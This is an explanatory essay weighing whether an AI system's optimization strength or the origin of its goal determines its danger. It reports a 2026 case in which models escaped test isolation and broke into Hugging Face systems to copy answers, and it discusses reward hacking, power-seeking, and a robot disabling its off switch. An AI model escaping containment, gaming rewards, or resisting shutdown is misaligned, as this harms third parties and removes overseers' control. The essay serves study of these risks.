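# Whether optimization strength rather than goal origin determines AI danger

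## What the question asks: goal origin and optimization strength

AI safety researchers disagree about what makes a system dangerous. Some hold that the danger comes from the system's ability to achieve its goal, and that it matters little whether a person specified the goal or the system arrived at it on its own. Others hold that the goal's origin matters a great deal, or that the breadth of the goal and the access people give the system matter more than either its ability or the goal's origin. The dispute is also relevant to how governments and companies categorize AI risks.

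Auto-GPT is an open-source program that lets a language model prompt itself from step to step. In April 2023, a user told a modified version, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It tried to research nuclear weapons and recruit other AI agents. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

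OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a contrasting case. In July 2026 the company ran several models, including a highly capable unreleased one, through cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the models had to find a hidden answer inside a piece of test software, which would have harmed no one if they had stayed within that software. Instead they got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for solutions to copy.

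How sinister a goal sounds is evidently a poor guide to how much damage an AI does in pursuing it. But comparing these two cases cannot show whether a goal's origin matters, because people assigned the goal in both. The comparison also doesn't isolate optimization strength, because OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards and on its own research infrastructure.

### Agents, goals and proxies

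Such systems are called AI agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of these systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted. It loosely describes an agent as a system that can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do so, affects the world with little human mediation, and acts as if pursuing an objective. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, similarly describes agents as systems that perform complex tasks adaptively and use tools to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

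The words "as if" matter in that description because the system does not have to want anything. For this dispute, a goal only needs to be a ranking of outcomes that predicts what the system does. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, and their own account also requires no human-like mental states.

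Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what will happen. Saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Attributing a goal to a route-finding program in a maze can pass, because an observer who can't predict its turn at each junction may still be able to predict where it will end up.

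People can seldom write down the full ranking they have in mind, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score for skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which approval was the proxy for correctness. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what people built the measure to track, and OpenAI applies the term to the hunt for copied solutions in July 2026. Proxies complicate the idea of a goal that people set, because someone who assigns a proxy has not asked for everything that satisfies it.

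### Where a goal can come from

An assigned goal is one that a person states to the system as an instruction, a task or a programmed objective. ChaosGPT had assigned goals. A trained-in goal is a goal or tendency that training produced, whether or not anyone intended it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin stayed in the same place throughout training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody had told the agent to go there, but training had rewarded that habit along with the intended one because both had led to the same place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

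A system can also adopt a goal from another agent. OpenAI lists this among the patterns behind the July 2026 break-ins, and reports that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along. The agent that passed on the goal got it from a person, from training or from yet another agent, so finding its origin may require tracing it back through several agents.

The remaining category is the self-generated goal, which a system adopts although nobody assigned it and no assigned goal requires it as a step. Clear cases are hard to find. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place agents that can generate their own goal structures in an unbounded way at the top of their six-level scale of goal complexity, but the same level includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives. An agent that fills in a vague instruction is still serving that instruction, so its goal has a different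 origin from one the agent generates itself. If someone orders a system to pick its own goals, those goals can be called both assigned and self-generated. A sceptic can also argue that training shaped whatever the system picks, which would make every self-generated goal a trained-in one. The category is probably defensible only as a claim about what most directly produced the goal.

Subgoals, which a system adopts only because they help it reach another goal, cause more trouble in practice. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut a company's cloud-computing bill by a fifth. The agent needs administrator rights to switch off idle servers, so getting those rights becomes an aim, though the manager never mentioned them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe this kind of planning as a hierarchy, with broad goals at the top, subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. The person usually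 supplies only the broad goals. An agent is useful because it fills in the rest, so most of its aims during a day's work are ones that no person stated.

The goal of getting administrator rights could be classed as either given or self-made. Nobody told the machine to pursue it, but the machine would drop it if the manager withdrew the request. A sensible rule is that a subgoal inherits the origin of the goal it serves, which works as long as the subgoal stays tied to that goal. OpenAI found that in July 2026 some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. This aim had started as a step toward an assigned task and outlasted it, and it is hard to say when such an aim stops being a given goal and becomes the machine's own.

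### Measuring optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far a system can push outcomes toward the ones its goal ranks highest, out of all that could have happened. *Measuring Optimization Power* turns this into a number. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the goal. Find the outcome the system achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. A small share means that the system hit a small target. The negative base-2 logarithm of the share gives the strength in bits:

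strength = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes, a system that brings about the best one has hit a target of 1/1,024. That takes 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A system that brings about the fourth best has hit a target of 4/1,024, or 1/256, which takes 8 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

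*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends this score from single outcomes to actions with uncertain results by averaging. An action that produces the best of the 1,024 outcomes half the time and the 512th best the other half scores 5.5 bits, the average of 10 bits and 1 bit.

A plain count treats every outcome as equally likely in the system's absence, which is rarely true. The same post replaces that assumption with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Two bits then mean that the chance of doing this well by default was one in four. The result now depends on the choice of default. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default chance is one half in the city and 1 in 1,024 in the desert, the same taco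 counts for 1 bit or for 10. The commenter thinks that choosing the right default is essentially the whole problem. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to reason against. Anyone comparing actual systems has to rely on proxies, such as test scores or the length of the tasks a system can reliably finish.

The calculation does not include harm. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next toss. That happens about half the time anyway, so the AI can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power its checks that the coin is gone. Another reader proposes a program that must output ten million identical binary digits.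 Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so a few lines of code score 9,999,999 bits.

Yudkowsky replies to the second example that the task looks easy only because people see the short solution at once, and that a searcher trying strings at random would find it very hard. This is a fair point about difficulty, but it doesn't connect bits with danger, and the harmless printout still scores about ten million times as high as the machine around the star. Anyone who says that strength determines danger must therefore mean strength at steering the wider world across many kinds of problem. Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is closer to this than a count of bits on any single task.

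### Capability, autonomy and reach

Capability covers the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. It contributes to optimization strength but is not the same thing. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that a fool given the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can steer events further than Einstein could, without becoming any cleverer. Conversely, a brilliant system on a computer with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to steers nothing. Because access affects the measure of strength, a comparison between strong and weak systems has to hold access equal. Otherwise the view that access matters more than strength becomes true or false by definition.

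Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. A weak system can be highly autonomous, as ChaosGPT was when it largely prompted itself, and a very strong one may need a person's approval before every action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people judge who or what caused a harm, varied autonomy across its scenarios without changing the AI's efficacy, generality or goal complexity, so autonomy can be separated from those properties at least in hypothetical cases.

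Reach is how many people, systems and resources a system's actions can affect. A Go program can beat every human player without affecting anything beyond the board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a related idea, efficacy, which combines an agent's control over its environment with how consequential that environment is. On their scale of 0 to 5, comprehensive control of a simulation and constrained control of a physical setting both rate a 3. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. They also stress that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools people attach to it.

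Goal scope is how much of the world a goal gives a system reason to affect, and over what period. Unlike reach, which depends on the deployment, goal scope depends on the goal itself. Propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do.

### Three readings of "strength determines danger"

The slogan can mean that strength is sufficient for danger, so that almost any goal becomes dangerous in a strong enough system. The machine that turns the planet into paperclips illustrates this reading. Refuting it would require some reason to think that certain goals stay safe at every level of strength. One strong but harmless system would not be enough, because defenders can always place the threshold higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rejects this reading for loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no practical way to regain it.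 According to the report, loss of control requires capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. A defender might answer that a strong enough system would find its own opportunities, and that nearly any goal would give it the propensity.

It can also mean that danger requires strength, so weak systems may be a nuisance but never a catastrophe. ChaosGPT fits this necessity reading well. But people can put a weak system in control of something powerful. A crude controller on the gates of a dam could flood a valley without pursuing any goal very skilfully. The reading is most plausible for harms that people would notice and try to stop, since the system would have to overcome their resistance. It looks doubtful for accidents.

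The remaining possibility is that once strength is known, the origin of the goal adds no information. In the notation of probability, this redundancy reading is:

P(harm | strength, origin) = P(harm | strength)

where the bar means "given". The claim that a goal people set is as hazardous as one the machine forms for itself needs this reading, and arguments for the other two do not establish it. Suppose danger does require strength. Origin might still divide the strong systems into safer and less safe ones. Or suppose that strength beyond some threshold guarantees disaster. Origin would then be idle above the threshold and could matter a good deal below it, which is where any system that people can still correct would be.

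Much also depends on whether the goal itself is known. Someone can read an assigned goal before the system starts. A trained-in goal may first show itself in a situation that nobody tested, as it did with the coin. Origin could then be informative about danger simply because it predicts how well people know what the system is aiming at, even if it has no effect of its own. A more careful version of the claim adds the goal to what is given on both sides:

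P(harm | strength, goal, origin) = P(harm | strength, goal)

This claim is easier to believe but less useful, because applying it requires knowing the system's goal, which people often don't. To test it, researchers could compare pairs of systems with the same strength, access and goal, where one system got the goal from an instruction and the other from training, and count how often each does harm.

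## The case that strength makes almost any goal dangerous

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then, checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond their designers' understanding and can act faster than anyone can work out what they are doing. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

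Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People chose the purpose in both examples. The factory is dangerous, even though it isn't clever, because it carries out its owner's request faster than the owner can discover that the request was wrong.

### The Outcome Pump and the paperclip maximizer

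Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes some futures likelier than others without planning or wanting anything. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the Pump keeps 1 in 100 heads and 99 in 100 tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

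In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't understand English, so the user shows it her photo and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Every wish also makes a reset nearly certain if anyone presses the Pump's Emergency Regret Button, which should steer the Pump away from upsetting its user. But a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because the mother may then fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky thinks the patches would never end, because what a person counts as a rescue depends on everything the person values, including the mother's health, her state of mind and the family dog.

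Yudkowsky's essay sorts genies into those that a wisher can safely ask to do whatever the wisher should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A genie can therefore be safe because it shares all of the wisher's standards or because it is weak, and the classification does not depend on who chose the wish.

The paperclip maximizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the assignment more explicit, with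 an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of maximizing its paperclip output. In a Salon interview, *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom said that the goal "could be anything" once an AI with an explicit goal had become smart enough. On this reading, the machine is doing what its makers set it to do, though other writers take the paperclips to stand for a goal that nobody chose.

Bostrom later named the failures in these stories, and the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* summarizes his terms. Perverse instantiation means satisfying a goal in a way its programmers did not intend, as in the story of the exploding building. Infrastructure profusion means turning large parts of the accessible universe into equipment that serves the goal, as in the story of the paperclip factories. A bad shortcut is enough to produce the explosion, while the factories also require a machine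 that has a use for unlimited resources.

### Omohundro's drives and Russell's variables

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, considers a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The paper argues that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because each one raises the number of games it can expect to win. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His later treatment, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), explains that the name also reflects how widely the same subgoals appear across different systems.

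Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* combines two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. If both are true, a machine will not outgrow a bad goal by becoming more intelligent, and people can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goal.

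Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that an objective usually depends on only some of the variables a system can affect. A system that optimizes the objective will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

### The argument as numbered premises

Put together, these writers' points give the following argument:

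1. A goal that people state leaves out some of the things they value.
2. Strong pursuit of the goal drives what it leaves out to extremes.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so a strong system will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.
4. Therefore a strong enough system is dangerous with almost any goal that people state.

The argument's premises don't depend on who set the goal. Its proponents focused on stated goals because they were mostly warning people who would state them. The argument also applies to a goal that training produced or that a machine chose for itself, since such a goal could leave out human values too. In that sense, a goal people set would be as dangerous as one the machine forms.

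The extension is weaker than it looks because some sources of goals may tend to leave out more than others, in which case a goal's origin would help predict how bad the omissions are. The premises therefore support only the more careful version of the redundancy reading, which assumes that both the goal and the optimization strength are known.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues on philosophical grounds that drives like Omohundro's need no separate origin. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose purposes come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Achieving such a purpose requires certain conditions, just as a saw must be hard if it is to cut. A machine that protects itself may therefore be serving a purpose that people gave it. Fourie also allows for tendencies that the purpose does not require, which arise from chance interactions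 between training, user inputs and surroundings.

ChaosGPT was assigned an openly hostile goal and posted two tweets, which makes it a useful contrast to the paperclip maximizer. On Omohundro's account, a strong system told only to destroy humanity would also have pursued global dominance and immortality, the other goals on the user's list, without being told to. The case can't show that strength is enough for disaster, because that would take a strong system doing great harm in pursuit of a harmless goal. ChaosGPT also had little access to anything dangerous, so its failure is about as consistent with the view that access matters most as with the view that strength does.

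### What a stated goal leaves out

The premise about omissions has everyday support. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan describe an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The request presumably didn't mention those reservations, because an ordinary person would not need to be told about them. They argue that nobody has ever been able to specify human intentions fully, and that people have relied on one another's judgment to fill the gap. They propose a measure, the genie coefficient, of how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

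A reader of that essay suggests telling the agent not to do things that no reasonable person would want. Bostrom made a similar proposal in the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclips. He wrote that people need not always define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really intended. This looks more practical now than it did then, because language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and seldom propose destructive solutions, such as burning the furniture, when asked to tidy a room.

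In a note added to the Outcome Pump essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects the reading that superintelligences would struggle to understand or predict human values. He says the essay was about how much a machine's goals would have to include before it was safe. An agent may know that gym members object to losing their places and still cancel their reservations.

This answer keeps the premise but changes it to concern what is missing from the goal the system actually pursues, which can differ from what the user left out of the instruction. An agent that treats "book me a class" as subject to ordinary decency has a fuller goal than the words contain, and training supplied the rest. For today's agents, then, how much is left out depends on both the assigned goal and how training has disposed the agent to interpret it. Yudkowsky could still reply that nobody has shown that these trained tendencies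 cover everything, or that they would persist in situations very unlike those in training.

The premise also has a limiting case. If the goal leaves nothing out, pursuing it harder only produces more of what people want. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would try to remain friendly, because becoming unfriendly would make that goal less likely to come about. Yudkowsky likewise counts a genie with all of the wisher's standards as safe at any level of power. Strength therefore multiplies an error in the goal and does not create one:

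harm from the goal ≈ error in the goal × strength of pursuit

This is only a sketch, since neither quantity has an agreed unit and the true relationship may have thresholds. It also ignores harm from mistaken beliefs, as when a system with a perfect goal misjudges a drug's side effects. But it shows how both sides can be partly right, because more strength increases harm if the error in the goal stays the same, while improving the goal reduces harm at any given strength. Defenders of the strength view must also claim that errors are never small enough in practice.

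### How strong pursuit produces extremes

Imagine that a town's water can go either to a paperclip factory or to everything else, and that without any steering every split is equally likely. The factory's output rises with the water it uses, and someone tells the system in charge to maximize output. On the measure of optimization strength, a system that scores *b* bits has reached the best 1/2ᵇ of the possible splits. The rest of the town is then left with very little:

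share of the water left for the town ≤ 1/2ᵇ

The town may keep half of its water at 1 bit of optimization, but it keeps less than a tenth of one percent at 10 bits. This happens because the objective omits the town's needs, not because the system is hostile to the town.

This result depends on the factory and the town competing for the same water, and on the factory always being able to use more. If its machines could use only 60% of the supply, even an extremely strong system would gain nothing by taking the other 40%. Similarly, if the objective left out the colour of the town hall, the system would have no reason to repaint it. Russell's point describes what often happens, and it is most worrying for goals that are never finished and that use things other people need.

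The Outcome Pump shows that the amount of strength can matter too. Suppose the mother has a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters will carry her out within twenty minutes, and a one in a million chance that an explosion will throw her out. If the user asks only that she be outside by then, a rescue is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion, and the wish takes about 3.3 bits. If the user instead asks for her to be a hundred metres away within five seconds, only the explosion can move her fast enough, and the wish takes about 20 bits. Both wishes are about her distance from the building, but the second is lethal because it demands so much distance in so little time.

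In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the general form of this worry, called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal may closely match what people value in the limited range of situations they are used to. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the two may diverge. The outcome that scores best on the wrong goal would then be no better, by human standards, than one picked at random. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map.

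Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone would still need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. As the researcher Katja Grace has pointed out, Yudkowsky's examples of fatal omissions, such as a future without boredom or one without consciousness, are rather particular. Other small errors might do little damage. A system that valued human health slightly too highly relative to art would probably produce a world with fewer museums, which is very different from a world turned into paperclips. The premise is therefore plausible for some errors, but its proponents have not shown that it applies to nearly all of them.

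### Whether most goals favour power

The claim about resources and survival has received the most formal treatment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent as following a path through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1, called its utility, and makes the choices that give the highest probability-weighted average score. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the scores at random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high score, no pattern of scores is ruled out, and the agent always prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) that the agent can bring about.

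In the simplest case, one path leads to outcome A for certain and another lets the agent choose A, B or C. Assume that no two outcomes have the same score. Two times in three, the agent's favourite is B or C, so it takes the path with the choice. One time in three its favourite is A, both paths are equally good, and it in effect tosses a coin. The chance that it takes the more powerful path is:

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6

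Tarsney proves more generally that when one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.

An agent is certain to prefer an option that expands its possibilities in every direction. Suppose one path gives outcomes A, B and C a one in three chance each, while a second path also lets the agent move some probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent prefers, it can do better on the second path, and it would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to gain that extra power. Money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this because they are useful for so many purposes. Survival also fits the pattern, since a destroyed agent is left with one fixed set of chances, which a surviving agent could usually get by doing nothing.

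J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that results of this kind are interesting. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the theorems, though elementary, establish that agents will give something up to gain power, and that they bring survival and free information under one principle. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open how often an agent can gain power without giving up anything it cares about. Tarsney agrees that this will rarely or never happen exactly.

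Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney tries to cover them by counting how much an agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes are involved, but this gives a weaker result. In one example, the first path gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second path offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Although the second path offers more options, an agent will take it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference. A stricter condition, which requires the larger range to exceed the smaller in every direction after relabelling the outcomes, makes a random agent likely, though not certain, to favour power.

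Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. With ten possible outcomes, suppose that one path lets the agent rule out any single outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The other path lets it raise any single outcome to a chance of 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An easy-to-please agent gives nine outcomes a score of 1 and one outcome a score of 0. A hard-to-please agent does the reverse. Their expected scores are:

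| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Neither path gives more power in a sense that predicts both choices. Tarsney concludes that predicting such choices can require substantive information about the process that produced the agent's goals. This supports the view that the origin of goals matters, even though the theory was supposed to make origin unnecessary.

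The strength view is more convincing when an agent could gain overwhelming power, because the agent's exact goal then matters less for predicting whether it will seek power. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent in the model, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A system with a good chance of gaining such power would be tempted under most goals, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require large sacrifices. The theory predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where no agent can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

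Gallow also raises a broader doubt, finding that random desires push an agent toward preserving those desires and keeping more choices open later, but not toward acquiring resources or staying alive as such. Keeping more choices open is close to what Tarsney calls power, so the two disagree mainly about whether such tendencies are strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney's best reply is that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and leaves open that they may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

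Other objections concern the step from seeking power to causing harm. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) criticizes Omohundro's chess robot because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space it searches. This seems right about ordinary chess software, which considers moves on a board and cannot consider buying more computers. The objection is weaker against an agent that models the wider world and can act in it. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

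In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that a machine need not be malevolent to cause a catastrophe, but deny that greater capability alone makes it more dangerous. They argue that the danger from a system acting autonomously also depends on its access to the outside world, its persistence and the weakness of the safeguards around it. The usual reply, that a strong enough system would find its own opportunities, assumes that the system already has enough access to begin.

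### Whether anyone's values would be safe

Carlsmith points out that if small errors in a goal are fatal under extreme optimization, the argument applies to people as well as machines. Someone who sincerely wants the best for everyone may still have a slightly different idea of what is best than others do. If that person gained unlimited power and pursued that idea as hard as possible, then by the same logic everyone else should expect a world nearly worthless by their own standards, as they would with a paperclip maximizer.

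Carlsmith's examples make this less far-fetched. Yudkowsky has suggested that a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent inside simulated experiences, would lose nearly everything of value, yet some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome such futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree on most everyday questions, but at the extreme one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would leave it empty. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to a single person, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book.

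One reply is that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But Carlsmith does not accept the bleak conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. Carlsmith thinks it more useful to recognize that people have never relied on identical values alone. They also depend on checks and balances that stop anyone from imposing one set of values on everyone else. On this view, the danger comes largely from a single agent's unchecked power, and a goal assigned by a person offers no special protection. Bostrom had already warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves.

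Dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith notes that a world of competing staple-maximizers and thumbtack-maximizers could still have no place for humans, so agents with decent values need enough power to protect themselves. A commenter on the essay objects that if we should fear powerful agents with different values, then ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, since each new person has different values and reduces their share of power. That conclusion seems absurd, and it is a good reason not to treat every difference in values as a threat. But a new person can't overrule everyone else, so the objection doesn't apply to the case Wiener and Bostrom had in mind.

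Defenders of the strength view can respond to Carlsmith's point in two ways. They can hold that small errors are always fatal, in which case no person's goal is safe in a strong enough system. Or they can say they would trust some decent people with such a system, which means that a goal can be close enough to human values without matching them exactly. They would then need to know which goals are close enough, and a goal's origin may be part of the evidence.

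## The case that the origin of the goal matters

Writers who think a goal's origin matters disagree about which origin is dangerous. Some consider goals assigned by people fairly safe, because machines have no inherited urges to add to them. Others fear the goals that training produces, because nobody chose them. A few philosophers suggest that a machine able to set its own goals could be less dangerous than one that can't, since it might reconsider a bad goal.

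### Machines without evolved drives

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, does not create that drive "any more than horns do". The two go together in humans because our ancestors evolved in social groups where dominance was an advantage. AI systems have no such history, so on this view a machine would seek to dominate only if someone built that drive into it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an extract from the article and the online argument that followed.

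The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He treats intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says this is different from wanting something. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that it need not want anything good. Pinker also thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine that wrecked a city to make paperclips would not be very intelligent. This argument assumes that the machine has another goal to weigh against making paperclips.

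Russell replied to LeCun and Zador by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He modeled its situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and may earn a reward. There is some chance, *p*, that a human will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

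LeCun answered that designers would simply add a term to the objective to prevent this, just as carmakers fit brakes. Suppose the robot receives a penalty, λ, for pressing the button. Pressing it is then worth 1 − λ, so the robot presses only if λ is smaller than *p*, and a penalty larger than the value of the coffee always stops it. But this penalty covers only the button. If the robot could lock away its own off switch without penalty, it would do that and again expect the full 1. Zador similarly suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around the switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

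LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether designers can foresee enough of the ways a goal might go wrong. LeCun thought designers could add new terms to the objective whenever problems appeared, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very intelligent but reached billions of people. The example partly supports both. People gave a far-reaching system a bad goal and were able to change it, although a ranking algorithm cannot resist being changed.

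LeCun also argued more directly that origin matters, because subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. He asked why, if this were not so, non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. The example isn't decisive, because an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others. In Russell's model, a subgoal is as strong as the main goal makes it, and the robot will accept any loss up to *p* to avoid being switched off. Subgoals and hardwired objectives differ more clearly in how long they last. As LeCun pointed out, the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, whereas an evolved fear of death doesn't end with a task.

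Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, summed up the 2019 debate as a question of whether people can handle goals that don't match their values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner later complained that everyone involved should instead have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given what people believe about the AI's objective. Tarsney's theorems about random goals address a version of that question.

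LeCun and Zador don't deny that optimization strength matters, but they dispute that it is enough to make an AI dangerous. LeCun's list of safeguards relies partly on relative strength, since it includes a specialized AI that would defeat a rogue one if both had similar computing resources. But he also held that existential threats have to be explicitly designed, so the danger also depends on the designers' competence and intentions.

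### Whether AI systems should have goals at all

The argument from evolution works best for machines that have only the drives someone designed. It applies less clearly to language models because they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. LeCun agrees that this makes them unsafe and has proposed a different kind of system.

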